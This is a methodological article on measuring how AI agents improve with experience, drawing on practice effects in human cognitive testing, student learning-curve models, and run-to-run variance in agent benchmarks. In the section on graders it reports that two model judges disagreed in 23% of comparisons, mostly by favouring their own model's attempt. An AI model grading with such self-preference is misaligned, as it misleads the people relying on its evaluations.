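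The same caution applies to two agents that both score 70, one from a fresh start and the other after a month on similar tasks. The first will probably do better in a new workplace. The second may be more useful to the company where it spent the month, for example because it has learned the company's invoice format, even if it is no better anywhere else. Psychologists treat test-specific skill as contamination because people's jobs don't consist of taking the test, but an agent's job often consists of more tasks like the ones it has already done.

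### Changing the questions

The most obvious remedy for practice effects is to ask different questions the second time. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob analyzed data from adults aged 18 to over 80 who took a battery of 16 tests two or three times, at intervals of a day to a few weeks, with some getting identical questions and others new ones. According to Yang's summary, new questions greatly reduced the gains on most of the memory and reasoning tests. On tests of spatial visualization and perceptual speed, people gained almost as much with new questions as with identical ones.

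Yang and colleagues tested 31 older adults over eight sessions and never repeated a question. Participants still gave more correct answers over time on tests of reasoning, speed and visual attention, and memory for individual questions cannot explain these gains. The proportion of attempted questions they got right rose steadily only in reasoning, so on the other two tests they improved mainly by attempting more questions.

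If the second form of a test has new questions and they are easier, scores go up without any practice effect. Experimenters can give form A first to half the participants and form B first to the other half, which balances the difference in difficulty across the group but not for any one person.

*Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams* describes a small body of research suggesting that people who fail a professional exam gain no unfair advantage from retaking the same version. This may be because remembering a question helps little if they never learned the answer. If so, an agent's gain on repeated tasks should depend heavily on whether it learns which of its earlier answers were right.

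### Comparing people with different test histories

Instead of trying to prevent practice effects, researchers can measure them in a comparison group that takes the same tests on the same schedule. Racine, Gou and colleagues (2018), in *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning*, followed 560 people aged 70 or over who had major surgery, and 118 similar people who did not. Everyone took a set of cognitive tests at the start and again several times over 18 months. The simplest correction subtracts the comparison group's average gain from each patient's score:

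$\text{corrected score}_t = \text{observed score}_t - (\bar{c}_t - \bar{c}_0)$

Here $\bar{c}_0$ is the comparison group's average on the first test and $\bar{c}_t$ is its average at time $t$. In the uncorrected scores, patients appeared to improve or stay the same after surgery, but the corrected scores fell sharply and then returned to the starting level.

Some patients developed delirium, a state of acute confusion, after their operations. They declined more than the other patients, and the difference between the groups was much the same with or without the correction. Subtracting the same number from everyone cannot change the difference between groups. For the same reason, a series of tests can correctly show which of two agents is ahead but still give a false impression of whether either has improved.

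Practice may help some people more than others, in which case subtracting the average practice gain from everyone's second score is the wrong correction. *Retest effects in a diverse sample*, which covers 5,592 people who took the same tests twice over four years, compared this method with a regression that predicts each person's second score. Only the regression gave usable corrections.

Racine and colleagues also had to assume that the comparison group's abilities stayed the same for six months. That assumption is reasonable, but it would not be over six years, because the comparison group would age too. Over longer periods, researchers need people of the same age who have never taken the test.

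Rönnlund and colleagues used such people in a 2005 study of memory. When the original participants come back for their second test, the researchers recruit replacements of the same age and test them for the first time. If the groups are otherwise alike, the returners' lead over the newcomers is the practice effect. One complication is that people who come back tend to be healthier or more able than those who drop out. The method estimates this advantage from the first round, by comparing the people who later returned with everyone who took part, and subtracts it:

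$\text{practice effect} = (\text{returners}_2 - \text{newcomers}_2) - (\text{returners}_1 - \text{everyone}_1)$

The subscripts give the round of testing. Elman, Jak and colleagues (2018), in *Underdiagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, applied the formula to American men who served in the military during the Vietnam era. They tested 1,220 men at an average age of 56 and retested 995 of them about six years later, along with 170 newcomers.

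One of the tests measured memory for sequences of locations. With scores expressed in standard deviations from the first-round average, the calculation runs as follows:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Returners | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Everyone in the first round | 0.015 | – |
| Newcomers | – | −0.51 |

In the second round, the returners scored 0.40 higher than the newcomers. Subtracting the 0.015 by which they had led the full group at the start gives a practice effect of about 0.39. Their scores fell by 0.14 over six years, but would have fallen by about 0.53 without practice. Someone looking only for a rise in scores would have missed the practice effect.

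The correction doubled the proportion of returners classified as having developed mild cognitive impairment, from 4.5% on the raw scores to 9% on the corrected ones. Mild cognitive impairment is a decline in thinking or memory that can precede Alzheimer's disease, and doctors diagnose it partly by whether a person's scores fall below a cutoff.

These estimates of the practice effect depend on how well the returners and newcomers match. On a military aptitude test taken around age 20, the returners had averaged the 61st percentile and the newcomers the 54th, so Elman and colleagues adjusted for that score. The newcomers were also about a year older, which probably makes the practice effect look slightly too large. *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing* (Elman, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to four rounds over up to 20 years and included age in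 its model. Among men who attended every round, 12 of 30 measures showed a practice effect in the second round, 8 in the third and 7 in the fourth. The later rounds had fewer participants, so the drop from 12 to 7 may partly reflect lower statistical power.

A waitlist avoids the matching problem by assigning people at random before anyone takes a test. *Parameterizing Practice in a Longitudinal Measurement Burst Design* (Tamburri, McDowell and MacDonald, 2022) describes a study by Thorvaldsson and colleagues that randomly selected a third of its sample for testing between the ages of 70 and 81. The study did not test the rest during those years, then tested people from both groups from age 85 on. This is close to the fresh-start comparison, but because nobody can be in both groups, it can show only the average gain for the group, not how much any one person gained.

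### Testing in bursts

In a measurement-burst study, a researcher tests the same people several times within a few weeks, then does it again a year later. Ageing hardly affects scores over a few weeks, so changes within a burst are mostly due to practice, while changes between bursts also include the slower effects of age.

Tamburri and colleagues used this design with 304 people aged 64 to 92 and measured how inconsistent their response times were. On a simple task, inconsistency stayed the same within bursts and grew over the years. On a harder task, it fell within bursts but did not change over the years. With only one test a year, it would have been hard to tell whether performance on the harder task was stable or practice was hiding a decline. People whose responses became more inconsistent, including within a burst on the harder task, were more likely to have a cognitive impairment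 years later. How much someone gains from practice can therefore be useful information.

Bursts do not fully separate ageing from practice effects. Suppose someone scores 50, 53 and 54 in one burst and 51, 53 and 54 in the next, a year later. The 3-point drop from the end of the first burst to the start of the second could be due to ageing, or the person could have forgotten some of what they learned from the test. Whatever they did not forget also raises every score in the second burst. Salthouse found a modest negative relationship between short-term gains and long-term change, and so questioned whether short-term gains are a good guide to long-term practice effects. Tamburri and colleagues reply that Salthouse's analysis merged levels of the data that it should have kept separate.

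### Deciding whether one person has changed

A doctor with a single patient needs to know whether that patient's change is larger than practice and chance would produce. The reliable change index answers this by subtracting the expected practice effect and dividing by the amount of noise in a difference between two scores:

$\text{RCI} = \frac{(x_2 - x_1) - (\bar{c}_2 - \bar{c}_1)}{s\sqrt{2(1 - r)}}$

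The patient's scores are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the comparison group's averages are $\bar{c}_1$ and $\bar{c}_2$. In the denominator, $s$ is the standard deviation of the test and $r$ is its reliability, which is 1 for a test without measurement error. The error in one score has variance $s^2(1-r)$. A difference between two scores contains two such errors, which is why the formula has a 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution and practice helps everyone equally, 95% of people who have not really changed will have an index between −1.96 and 1.96.

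For example, a test might have a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.90, and the comparison group might gain 4 points on it. The denominator is $15\sqrt{0.2}$, or 6.71.

| Scores | Change | Index without practice correction | Index with practice correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, then 114 | +14 | 2.09 | 1.49 |
| 100, then 90 | −10 | −1.49 | −2.09 |

Correcting for practice reverses both conclusions. The first patient's 14-point rise, which looked like a real improvement, is within the range of chance. The second patient's 10-point fall, which looked like chance, is a reliable decline because the patient should have gained 4 points from practice.

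If some people benefit from practice much more than others, this denominator is too small and researchers using the index will find too many changes. They can replace the denominator with the standard deviation of the changes observed in the comparison group. Studies disagree about whether patients with mild cognitive impairment benefit from practice at all. Duff, Atkinson and colleagues suggest in *Short-term practice effects in mild cognitive impairment* that this may be partly because researchers calculate change in different ways.

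### From people to agents

When a provider replaces an agent's model but keeps its notes, the agent is much like a person who ages between two tests. A person who returns for a second test is like an agent with carried state, and Rönnlund's newcomers, who were taking the test for the first time, correspond to the new model with no notes, which serves as a fresh-start control.

The results on identical and alternate forms also carry over, and the danger is greater for agents. People remember some of the questions from a test they took last year, whereas an agent can save every answer to a file and copy it out. Repeating identical tasks may therefore measure little except memory for those tasks. The remedy is to include new tasks of the same kind and give both sets to a fresh-start agent as well:

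| | Same tasks again | New tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| From a fresh start | 50 | 50 |
| With experience | 80 | 58 |

In this invented example, the agent gains 30 points on tasks it has already seen but only 8 on new ones. The fresh-start row shows that the new tasks are equally hard for this agent. Testers need the same check for alternate forms of a human test, but often cannot get it. The new tasks also have to differ in more than names and numbers. Otherwise the agent may reuse the old solution, as people do with near-copies.

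An experimenter can copy and reset an agent but not a person, which is an important difference between the two kinds of testing. Most of the work in the human designs goes into finding a substitute for the same person without the experience, but an experimenter can test the same agent without it. This removes the need to correct for dropouts or for newcomers who are a year older. By repeating the test enough times with and without the experience, the experimenter can also estimate the gain for an individual agent instead of a group average.

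Copying also removes the practice effect of repeated testing, which the human designs can only reduce. A person gets more practice with every test they take. With an agent, an experimenter can save a copy after each week of work, test the copy and discard it, while the original continues without having seen the test. The experimenter can then plot the agent's ability against its experience without any effect from the testing.

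But copies of one agent cannot replace a varied sample. The 170 newcomers in Elman and colleagues' study were different men, so their results give some evidence about other men of that age. Running 170 copies of one agent measures that agent precisely but gives hardly any information about other agents.

A reset agent may have seen the test before. Removing its notes returns it to its first day of deployment but leaves everything it learned in training. If the training data included the test questions, the fresh-start score already contains a practice effect, and the gain from experience will look small.

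## Statistical models of individual learning curves

Tutoring software records every answer a student gives, in order, so researchers can estimate each student's starting level and learning rate instead of comparing two test scores. These sequences of right and wrong answers resemble an agent's passes and failures on a series of tasks, so researchers can use the same models for both.

### Fitting a start and a rate

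Cen, Koedinger and Junker introduced the additive factors model in 2006. It predicts the log-odds that a student answers correctly, from the student, the skill and the amount of practice. For student $i$ on skill $k$,

$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_i + \beta_k + \gamma_k T_{ik}$

Here $\theta_i$ is the student's starting level, $\beta_k$ is higher for easier skills, $\gamma_k$ is how fast students learn the skill, and $T_{ik}$ counts the student's earlier attempts at it. In this version, all students improve at the same rate on a given skill. A later version gives each student a rate of their own:

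$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta + \theta_i + \beta_k) + (\delta + \delta_i + \gamma_k)\,T_{ik}$

Now $\theta$ and $\delta$ are the average start and the average rate, and $\theta_i$ and $\delta_i$ are the student's departures from them.

To fit the model, researchers find the values that make the recorded answers most probable. Suppose a student's answers are wrong, wrong, right, right. A flat line at 50% gives this sequence a probability of 0.06. A line that starts at log-odds of −1 and rises by 1 per attempt predicts success rates of 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%, and gives the sequence a probability of 0.24. Steeper lines can make it more probable still, and for this student alone the best fit is infinitely steep.

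Four answers are too few to justify that conclusion. The model therefore assumes that students' rates follow a bell-shaped distribution, and it estimates the spread of that distribution from everyone's answers. Each student's estimated rate falls between the rate their own answers suggest and the average rate, and it is closer to the average when they have given few answers. This pull towards the average is called shrinkage, and models of this kind are called mixed-effects models.

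Shrinkage improves the estimates of individual students' learning rates but makes the students look too similar. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the error in estimating a rate from one student's answers has a standard deviation of 0.10. The raw estimates then have a standard deviation of 0.11, which is more than double the true value and mostly due to noise. Shrinkage keeps a fifth of each student's deviation from the mean, $0.05^2/(0.05^2+0.10^2)$, so the shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of 0.022, less than half the true value. The model also estimates the spread of the true rates directly, and that estimate is the one to report.

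### How much students differ in learning rate

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, found that learning rates hardly differed between students. They fitted the model with individual learning rates to 27 datasets from tutoring systems, online courses and educational games, covering 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 students from elementary school to college. According to the summary of these results in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026), the typical student got 65% right on the first attempt at a skill and gained 0.09 in log-odds per attempt. The middle half of students spanned 0.830 in starting level but only 0.018 per attempt in learning rate.

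By these figures, a student at the 25th percentile of starting level begins at a log-odds of about 0.20 and needs 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy (a log-odds of 1.39), while one at the 75th percentile begins at about 1.03 and needs 4. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate need about 8 and 7 attempts. Koedinger and colleagues concluded that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn.

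But the difference in starting level (0.830) and the difference in learning rate (0.018) are in different units, because only the rate is per attempt. After 46 attempts at a skill, the difference in rate adds up to the difference in starting level. Few students practise one skill that often, so the starting level matters more for them, but an agent may do hundreds of similar tasks. The difference in rate is also a fifth of the average rate, so a student at the 75th percentile learns about 22% faster than one at the 25th. Skycak likewise objects in *Critique of Paper* that the rates are less similar than the original paper's wording suggests.

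Skycak's other objection is that the count of attempts begins after students have had some instruction. The model treats what they learned from the lesson as starting knowledge, so a student who learned a lot from it and needs little practice can have the same estimated rate as one who learned little from it. The conditions also favoured learning, since the students were actively answering questions and getting immediate feedback, as one of the researchers notes in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*. Similar rates under those conditions don't imply similar rates in a lecture hall, or in a workplace where nobody corrects mistakes.

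Other researchers have found the same pattern in new data. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, analyzed 821,890 answers from more than 15,000 users of the mathematics tutor MATHia. Across six topics, the gap between students at the 25th and 75th percentiles ranged from 0.75 to 1.32 in starting level and from 0.006 to 0.118 in learning rate. Even the largest gap in rate, 0.118, was only about a quarter of the average rate for that topic, 0.45. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, which covers more than 612,000 interactions with a college chemistry course, reports that students' starting knowledge depended on their preparation in mathematics, but their learning rates barely did.

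These replications fitted data from software that gives students different amounts of practice. Many tutoring systems move students on once they master a skill, so fast learners stop early while struggling students keep practicing. In one of the college datasets that Lee and colleagues reanalyzed, 16% of the practice sequences contained 80% of the answers. Learning also tends to slow down, so a straight line fitted to a student's first ten attempts is steeper than one fitted to three hundred. Rates estimated from such different amounts of practice therefore measure different things.

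Lee and colleagues refitted the model in two ways. They first kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible for 20 datasets. The spread in starting levels changed by a median of only −1.5%, but the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. They then fitted short sequences, of up to ten attempts, separately from longer ones. In all nine datasets with enough data, rates varied more in the short sequences, by a median of 233%. In one high-school geometry dataset, the average rate was 0.204 with a standard deviation of 0.103 in short sequences, and 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.014 in long ones. A student one standard deviation above average therefore learns three times as fast as a student one standard deviation below in the short sequences, but only 1.4 times as fast in the long ones.

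Shrinkage cannot explain these changes, because Lee and colleagues estimated the spread directly. Shrinkage does affect the original figure of 0.018, which is the range of the shrunken estimates. In the refit of the full data, the shrunken estimates had a median range of 0.020. The direct estimate of the standard deviation had a median of 0.025, which corresponds to a range of about 0.034. So shrinkage probably hid some differences in rate, but the choice of which attempts to include mattered more.

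Lee and colleagues leave open how much students really differ, and do not claim that the short sequences give the true spread. Simpson and colleagues expected larger differences in learning rate where every student gets the same number of attempts. There is good evidence that students start at very different levels, but it is not settled whether they learn at nearly the same rate, and the student results are no basis for assuming that AI agents do.

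### Knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1995, starts from a different picture of learning. A student either knows a skill or does not, and can switch from not knowing to knowing at any attempt. The model has four parameters for each skill:

- $K_0$, the probability that the student knows the skill at the start
- $T$, the probability that a student who does not know it learns it from one attempt
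- $g$ (guess), the probability of a right answer without knowing the skill
- $s$ (slip), the probability of a wrong answer despite knowing it

If $K_n$ is the probability that the student knows the skill after $n$ attempts, then

$K_{n+1} = K_n + T(1-K_n)$

$P(\text{correct on the next attempt}) = K_n(1-s) + (1-K_n)g$

*Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) showed that very different parameters can produce the same performance curve. Its three examples below all have $T = 0.1$ and $s = 0.05$.

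| Model | Knows at start | Guess | Correct on attempt 1 | Correct on attempt 10 | Knows by attempt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Guess | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Reading Tutor | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

In the first model, more than half of the students know the skill at the start and another 27% learn it by the tenth attempt. In the third, almost nobody knows it at the start and about 61% learn it. A tutor using the third model would prescribe eight more attempts than one using the first before treating the skill as mastered.

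The reason is visible in the formula for the average curve, which van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, derived:

$P(\text{correct after } n \text{ attempts}) = (1-s) - (1-s-g)(1-K_0)(1-T)^n$

Prior knowledge $K_0$ and guessing $g$ affect the curve only through the product $(1-s-g)(1-K_0)$. If one rises and the other falls enough to keep the product the same, the curve does not change. The rate $T$ is not part of this trade-off because it determines how quickly the curve levels off.

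The ambiguity disappears when researchers fit each student's sequence of answers instead of the average. The first and third models have the same average success rate on the second attempt (0.57 and 0.58), but they make very different predictions once we know how the first attempt went:

| Model | Correct on attempt 2 after a right answer | Correct on attempt 2 after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
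| Knowledge | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Reading Tutor | 0.58 | 0.57 |

A right answer proves that the student knows the skill if guessing is impossible, but it is only weak evidence when the guess rate is 0.53. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, also conclude that the data can determine all four parameters under mild conditions. Anyone studying agents should therefore keep the result of every attempt in every run, because the average curve omits the information needed to tell these models apart.

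Real data can still leave the parameters poorly determined. Beck and Chang fitted the model to recordings of 360 children reading aloud, treating each of 3,532 words as a separate skill. They fitted one version with assumptions about which parameter values were plausible and one without. The two versions predicted almost equally well, scoring 0.620 and 0.614 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the first version implied that a child needs 15 attempts to master the word "twist", and the second implied 22,313.

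Beck and Chang also checked their estimates of prior knowledge against word frequency, since children should know common words better. Word frequency explained 16% of the variation in estimated prior knowledge in the version with assumptions and 1% in the other. For an agent, the fresh-start control is a much better check because it measures the starting score directly, although it still cannot separate knowledge from lucky guesses.

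Doroudi and Brunskill point out that the best-fitting values can also contradict what the parameters are supposed to mean. For example, the fit might imply that students who know a skill do worse than students who don't. They show that this can happen when the data come from a different kind of learning than the model assumes.

### What averaging hides

In knowledge tracing, every learner improves in a single step, yet the average curve is smooth. The same can happen with agents. Suppose an agent attempts the same kind of task eight times in each of four runs. In each run, the agent fails until it discovers a method that works, and then always succeeds.

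| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

No run improved gradually, even though the average did. On the third attempt, two runs have fully mastered the task and two cannot do it at all, so the average is 0.50. If the task were hazardous, an evaluator who took 0.50 as each copy's ability would be wrong about all four.

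The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that the shape of a group's learning curve does not reveal the shape of the individual curves. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam found that animals in conditioning experiments often went abruptly from untrained to trained behaviour, and that the familiar gradual curve came from averaging animals that changed at different times.

Individual learning is not always abrupt. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, followed Gallistel and colleagues' suggestion and fitted a flexible curve to each rat's data from a conditioning experiment. The rats often began to respond late, but their response rates then rose relatively gradually. The average curve for late, gradual learners can look much the same as the average curve for abrupt learners.

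Averaging can also change the mathematical form of a curve. Suppose two learners start with a failure rate of 100%, and with each attempt one's rate halves and the other's falls by 10%. Their average failure rate goes from 100% to 70%, 53% and 43%. These are successive falls of 30%, 24% and 19%, so learning seems to slow down, although each learner improves at a constant proportional rate. This happens because the fast learner soon has few failures left to eliminate, so the slow learner increasingly determines the average.

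Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that the "power law of practice", a long-standing finding that people's response times fall steeply at first and then ever more slowly, is an artefact of averaging people whose individual curves are closer to exponential. Evans, Brown and colleagues accept this in *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018). They compared several forms of curve using methods that allow for individual differences, and found most support for an exponential that begins after a delay. This may not hold when people are learning a new skill rather than getting faster at a task. Van de Sande cites a study of physics students in which a power law described even individuals better than an exponential did.

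Learners who leave early can distort the average in the opposite direction. If students stop practising a skill once they master it, the later points on the curve come from the students who find it hardest, and the average can stay flat while everyone improves. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Murray and colleagues that split such flat curves by groups of students and found learning in about 70% of the skills. An experiment that ends each agent's run at its first success would produce the same distortion.

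Lining up runs at their first success creates an apparent jump in performance even when there is no learning. If an agent always has a 50% chance of success, its success rate in the aligned data is necessarily zero before the first success and about 50% afterwards. A safer test is to fit one model with a sudden change and another with a gradual change, then compare how well they predict new data, though single runs may be too short for this. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, treat the choice between individual and averaged data as a trade-off, because both carry risks. Mixed-effects models are a compromise, since they keep the individual sequences but use data from all runs to estimate each run's curve.

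### What to fit for agents

A suitable model for agents adapts the one with individual rates. For agent $a$ in run $r$, on task $j$ after $t$ earlier tasks,

$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_a + u_r - d_j + (\lambda_a + v_r)\,f(t)$

Agent $a$ has starting level $\alpha_a$ and learning rate $\lambda_a$, and task $j$ has difficulty $d_j$. The terms $u_r$ and $v_r$ are run $r$'s deviations from the agent's average starting level and learning rate. The function $f$ gives the shape of the learning curve and equals zero at zero experience.

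If every run does the tasks in the same order, the model cannot separate learning from a steady decrease in task difficulty. More runs in that order do not help, because both explanations predict the same results. Difficulty must instead be estimated from fresh-start controls. In these controls, $t$ is zero wherever the task falls in the sequence, so the score depends only on the start level and the difficulty. Some tasks are harder for one agent than for another, so separate difficulty estimates for each agent are better when there are enough controls.

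For students, the start term $u_r$ captures real differences in prior knowledge, but runs of one agent begin as identical copies and should have the same start level. If the fitted starts vary a lot, some runs may have used a different version of the harness, or the runs may have diverged in their first few tasks faster than $f$ allows. Differences in the rate $v_r$ are easier to explain, since the agent may happen to write down a useful lesson early in one run but not in another. To measure those differences, researchers should report the direct estimate of the spread in $v_r$ and give all runs the same number of tasks.

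For $f$, it is worth comparing at least a straight line, a logarithm, a curve that levels off and a step whose timing differs between runs. The Weibull function, the flexible curve that Harris used, includes two of these:

$f(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/c)^m}$

With $m = 1$, the curve is an exponential that levels off. With a large $m$, it stays near zero until about task $c$ and then rises abruptly. Researchers can fit each form to some of the runs and check how well it predicts the remaining runs.

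Learning curves that fit equally well during an experiment can predict very different performance later. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% success rate. A straight line that adds 0.05 to its log-odds per task gives 62% after 10 tasks and 73% after 20. A curve that levels off, adding $1.5(1 - e^{-t/20})$ to the starting log-odds after $t$ tasks, gives 64% and 72%, which would be very hard to distinguish from the line in practice. After 100 tasks, the line gives 99% and the curve gives 82%. A twenty-task experiment could therefore show convincingly that this agent learns but give almost no help in predicting how good it will become.

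## Variation between runs and the number of runs needed

Fitting a learning curve requires repeated runs, because identical copies of an agent will get different scores on the same tasks. This variation is a bigger problem for studies of learning than for ordinary testing, because a gain from experience is the difference between two noisy scores, and comparing the gains of two agents involves four noisy scores.

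### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the fix. They tested all 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next piece of text. Each combination ran ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The agents carried nothing from one task to the next, so none of the variation came from learning.

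The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Many published improvements are no larger than 2 points.

A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable continuation, because of rounding errors and the way servers group requests. The standard deviation was larger at temperature 0 in four of the six pairings of model and harness, and the same in the other two. In one example, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B produced identical text for 93 tokens (the small units in which models read and write) and then worded the next step slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched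 the whole directory and solved the task.

Newer models also vary between runs. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 16 coding scenarios, each with two simulated users. The average score was stable across runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index, but individual results were much less consistent. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, the agent passed the formal checks every time in 15, never in one, and only sometimes in the other 16.

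Average scores also vary more between runs when the test has fewer tasks. If tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the average score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 5 points on 45. Experiments on learning often use sequences of tens of tasks, so a standard deviation of 5 points is plausible for them even without any variation added by state carried between tasks.

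### Why carried state adds variation

A lucky success on the third task can affect later tasks only if the agent has memory. If the agent keeps notes, the success may change what it writes down, and the notes can affect every later task.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this in web-browsing agents. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the distance between two places with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over a sphere. Occasionally the estimate was close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method in its notes as a useful strategy and used it on later tasks. Whether and when this happened depended on chance. The earlier the formula entered the notes, the more often the agent reused it.

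Ye and colleagues compared agents without memory to agents using one of two published memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, with three complete runs of each. On 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across 12 groups of tasks, the standard deviation averaged 1.4 points without memory, 1.9 with Agent Workflow Memory, and 2.4 with ReasoningBank.

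These standard deviations are rough estimates because each comes from only three runs. Ye and colleagues report that memory increased the variation in 17 of 24 comparisons, but the comparisons are not independent because each no-memory result appears in two of them. Memory probably increases variation, but it is unclear by how much.

Other experiments with memory show large differences between runs. *M$^\star$* (2026) describes a method that develops a memory program for each kind of task. In five complete runs on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, the method scored between 36.4% and 46.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Four of the five runs beat the best fixed alternative, which scored 37.3%, but a researcher who had done only the lowest-scoring run would have concluded that the method did not help.

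Errors are hard to remove once they are in an agent's memory. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly read their memory, act and compress the result into a new memory. A single error spread to later steps. Keeping the source material let the agent correct itself, but only while it fitted within the memory budget.

It is less clear how early a run's outcome is determined. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task typically start to differ within the first 1% of their text. But *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that successful and failed runs of the same task did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the usual solution path until more than halfway through. These findings are compatible if most early differences are harmless changes in wording and the harmful ones accumulate slowly. In that case, stopping a run early because it looks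 unusual would discard many runs that were going to succeed.

### Tasks, order, runs and graders

Repeating an experiment reduces only the variation that differs between the repeats. Suppose an experimenter uses $N$ tasks in $K$ different orders, with $R$ runs in total spread evenly over the orders, and has each run graded $G$ times. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average score is roughly

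$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{order}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{RG}$

Here $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ measures how much tasks differ in difficulty, and $\sigma_{\text{order}}$ measures how much a run's average score depends on the order of the tasks. The other two terms measure how much that average changes when the experimenter repeats the run in the same order and when a grader rescores the same run, respectively.

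Repeating runs doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. Even unlimited runs would therefore have reduced the uncertainty about a model's score on new problems by at most 23%.

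Repetition helps much more when comparing two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that most of the variation in question difficulty then cancels out. The remaining variation comes mainly from randomness in the models' answers, which averaging reduces. On a test with 164 questions, an analysis that ignored the pairing and used one answer per question could detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing the questions and averaging over many answers lowered this to between 2 and 4 points. The fresh-start comparison benefits in the same way, because both scores come from the same tasks.

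*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports that, for an agent with memory in a simulated household, task order contributed a standard deviation of 1.8 points and the model's sampling contributed 1.1. Averaging ten runs in a single order would leave an uncertainty of about 1.8 points, because repeating the same order reduces only the sampling part. Averaging ten runs in ten different orders would leave about 0.7 points.

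Task order can reverse a conclusion. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their default order, which runs roughly from easy to hard. In two shuffled orders, it lowered the rate by an average of 4.5 points. Shuffling is not always harmful, though. On a related benchmark with images, the same method did slightly better than no memory in both shuffled orders. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) presented the same five learning episodes in three orders, and a different method performed best in each.

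Many benchmarks use a language model to judge the results, and its judgments vary too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a judge score the same recorded attempts three times, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for two models. Complete reruns of agents built on the same two models gave 1.21 and 0.70. Three repeats are too few to estimate how much of the variation comes from the judge, but it could be a large part.

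Averaging over more runs does not remove a grader's consistent biases. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of attempts by those two models. The judges disagreed about the winner in 23% of comparisons, and in most of these disagreements each judge preferred its own model's attempt.

In a learning experiment, the grader can also change the agent's behaviour. If the agent sees its grades, a wrong grade can lead it to write a false lesson in its notes. Ye and colleagues found this when bugs in a benchmark's automatic checker made it mark correct answers as failures. Regrading the finished run would correct the score but not the decisions the agent made because of the false lesson.

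### Counting runs instead of tasks

Ten runs of 30 tasks produce 300 results but only ten independent observations, one per run, because results within a run can share a cause. If a bad note lowers an agent's score on the last 20 tasks of a run, those 20 results all reflect one accident.

The cost of this dependence follows from the correlation $\rho$ between results in the same run. With $m$ tasks per run, treating all the results as independent understates the variance by a factor of

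$1 + (m-1)\rho$

Results from the same run can be correlated, which increases the variance of their average by a factor called the design effect. With 10 runs of 30 tasks each and a correlation of only 0.1 between results in the same run, the design effect is 3.9, so the 300 results are equivalent to about 77 independent ones. An analysis that ignored the correlation would give error margins about half as wide as they should be.

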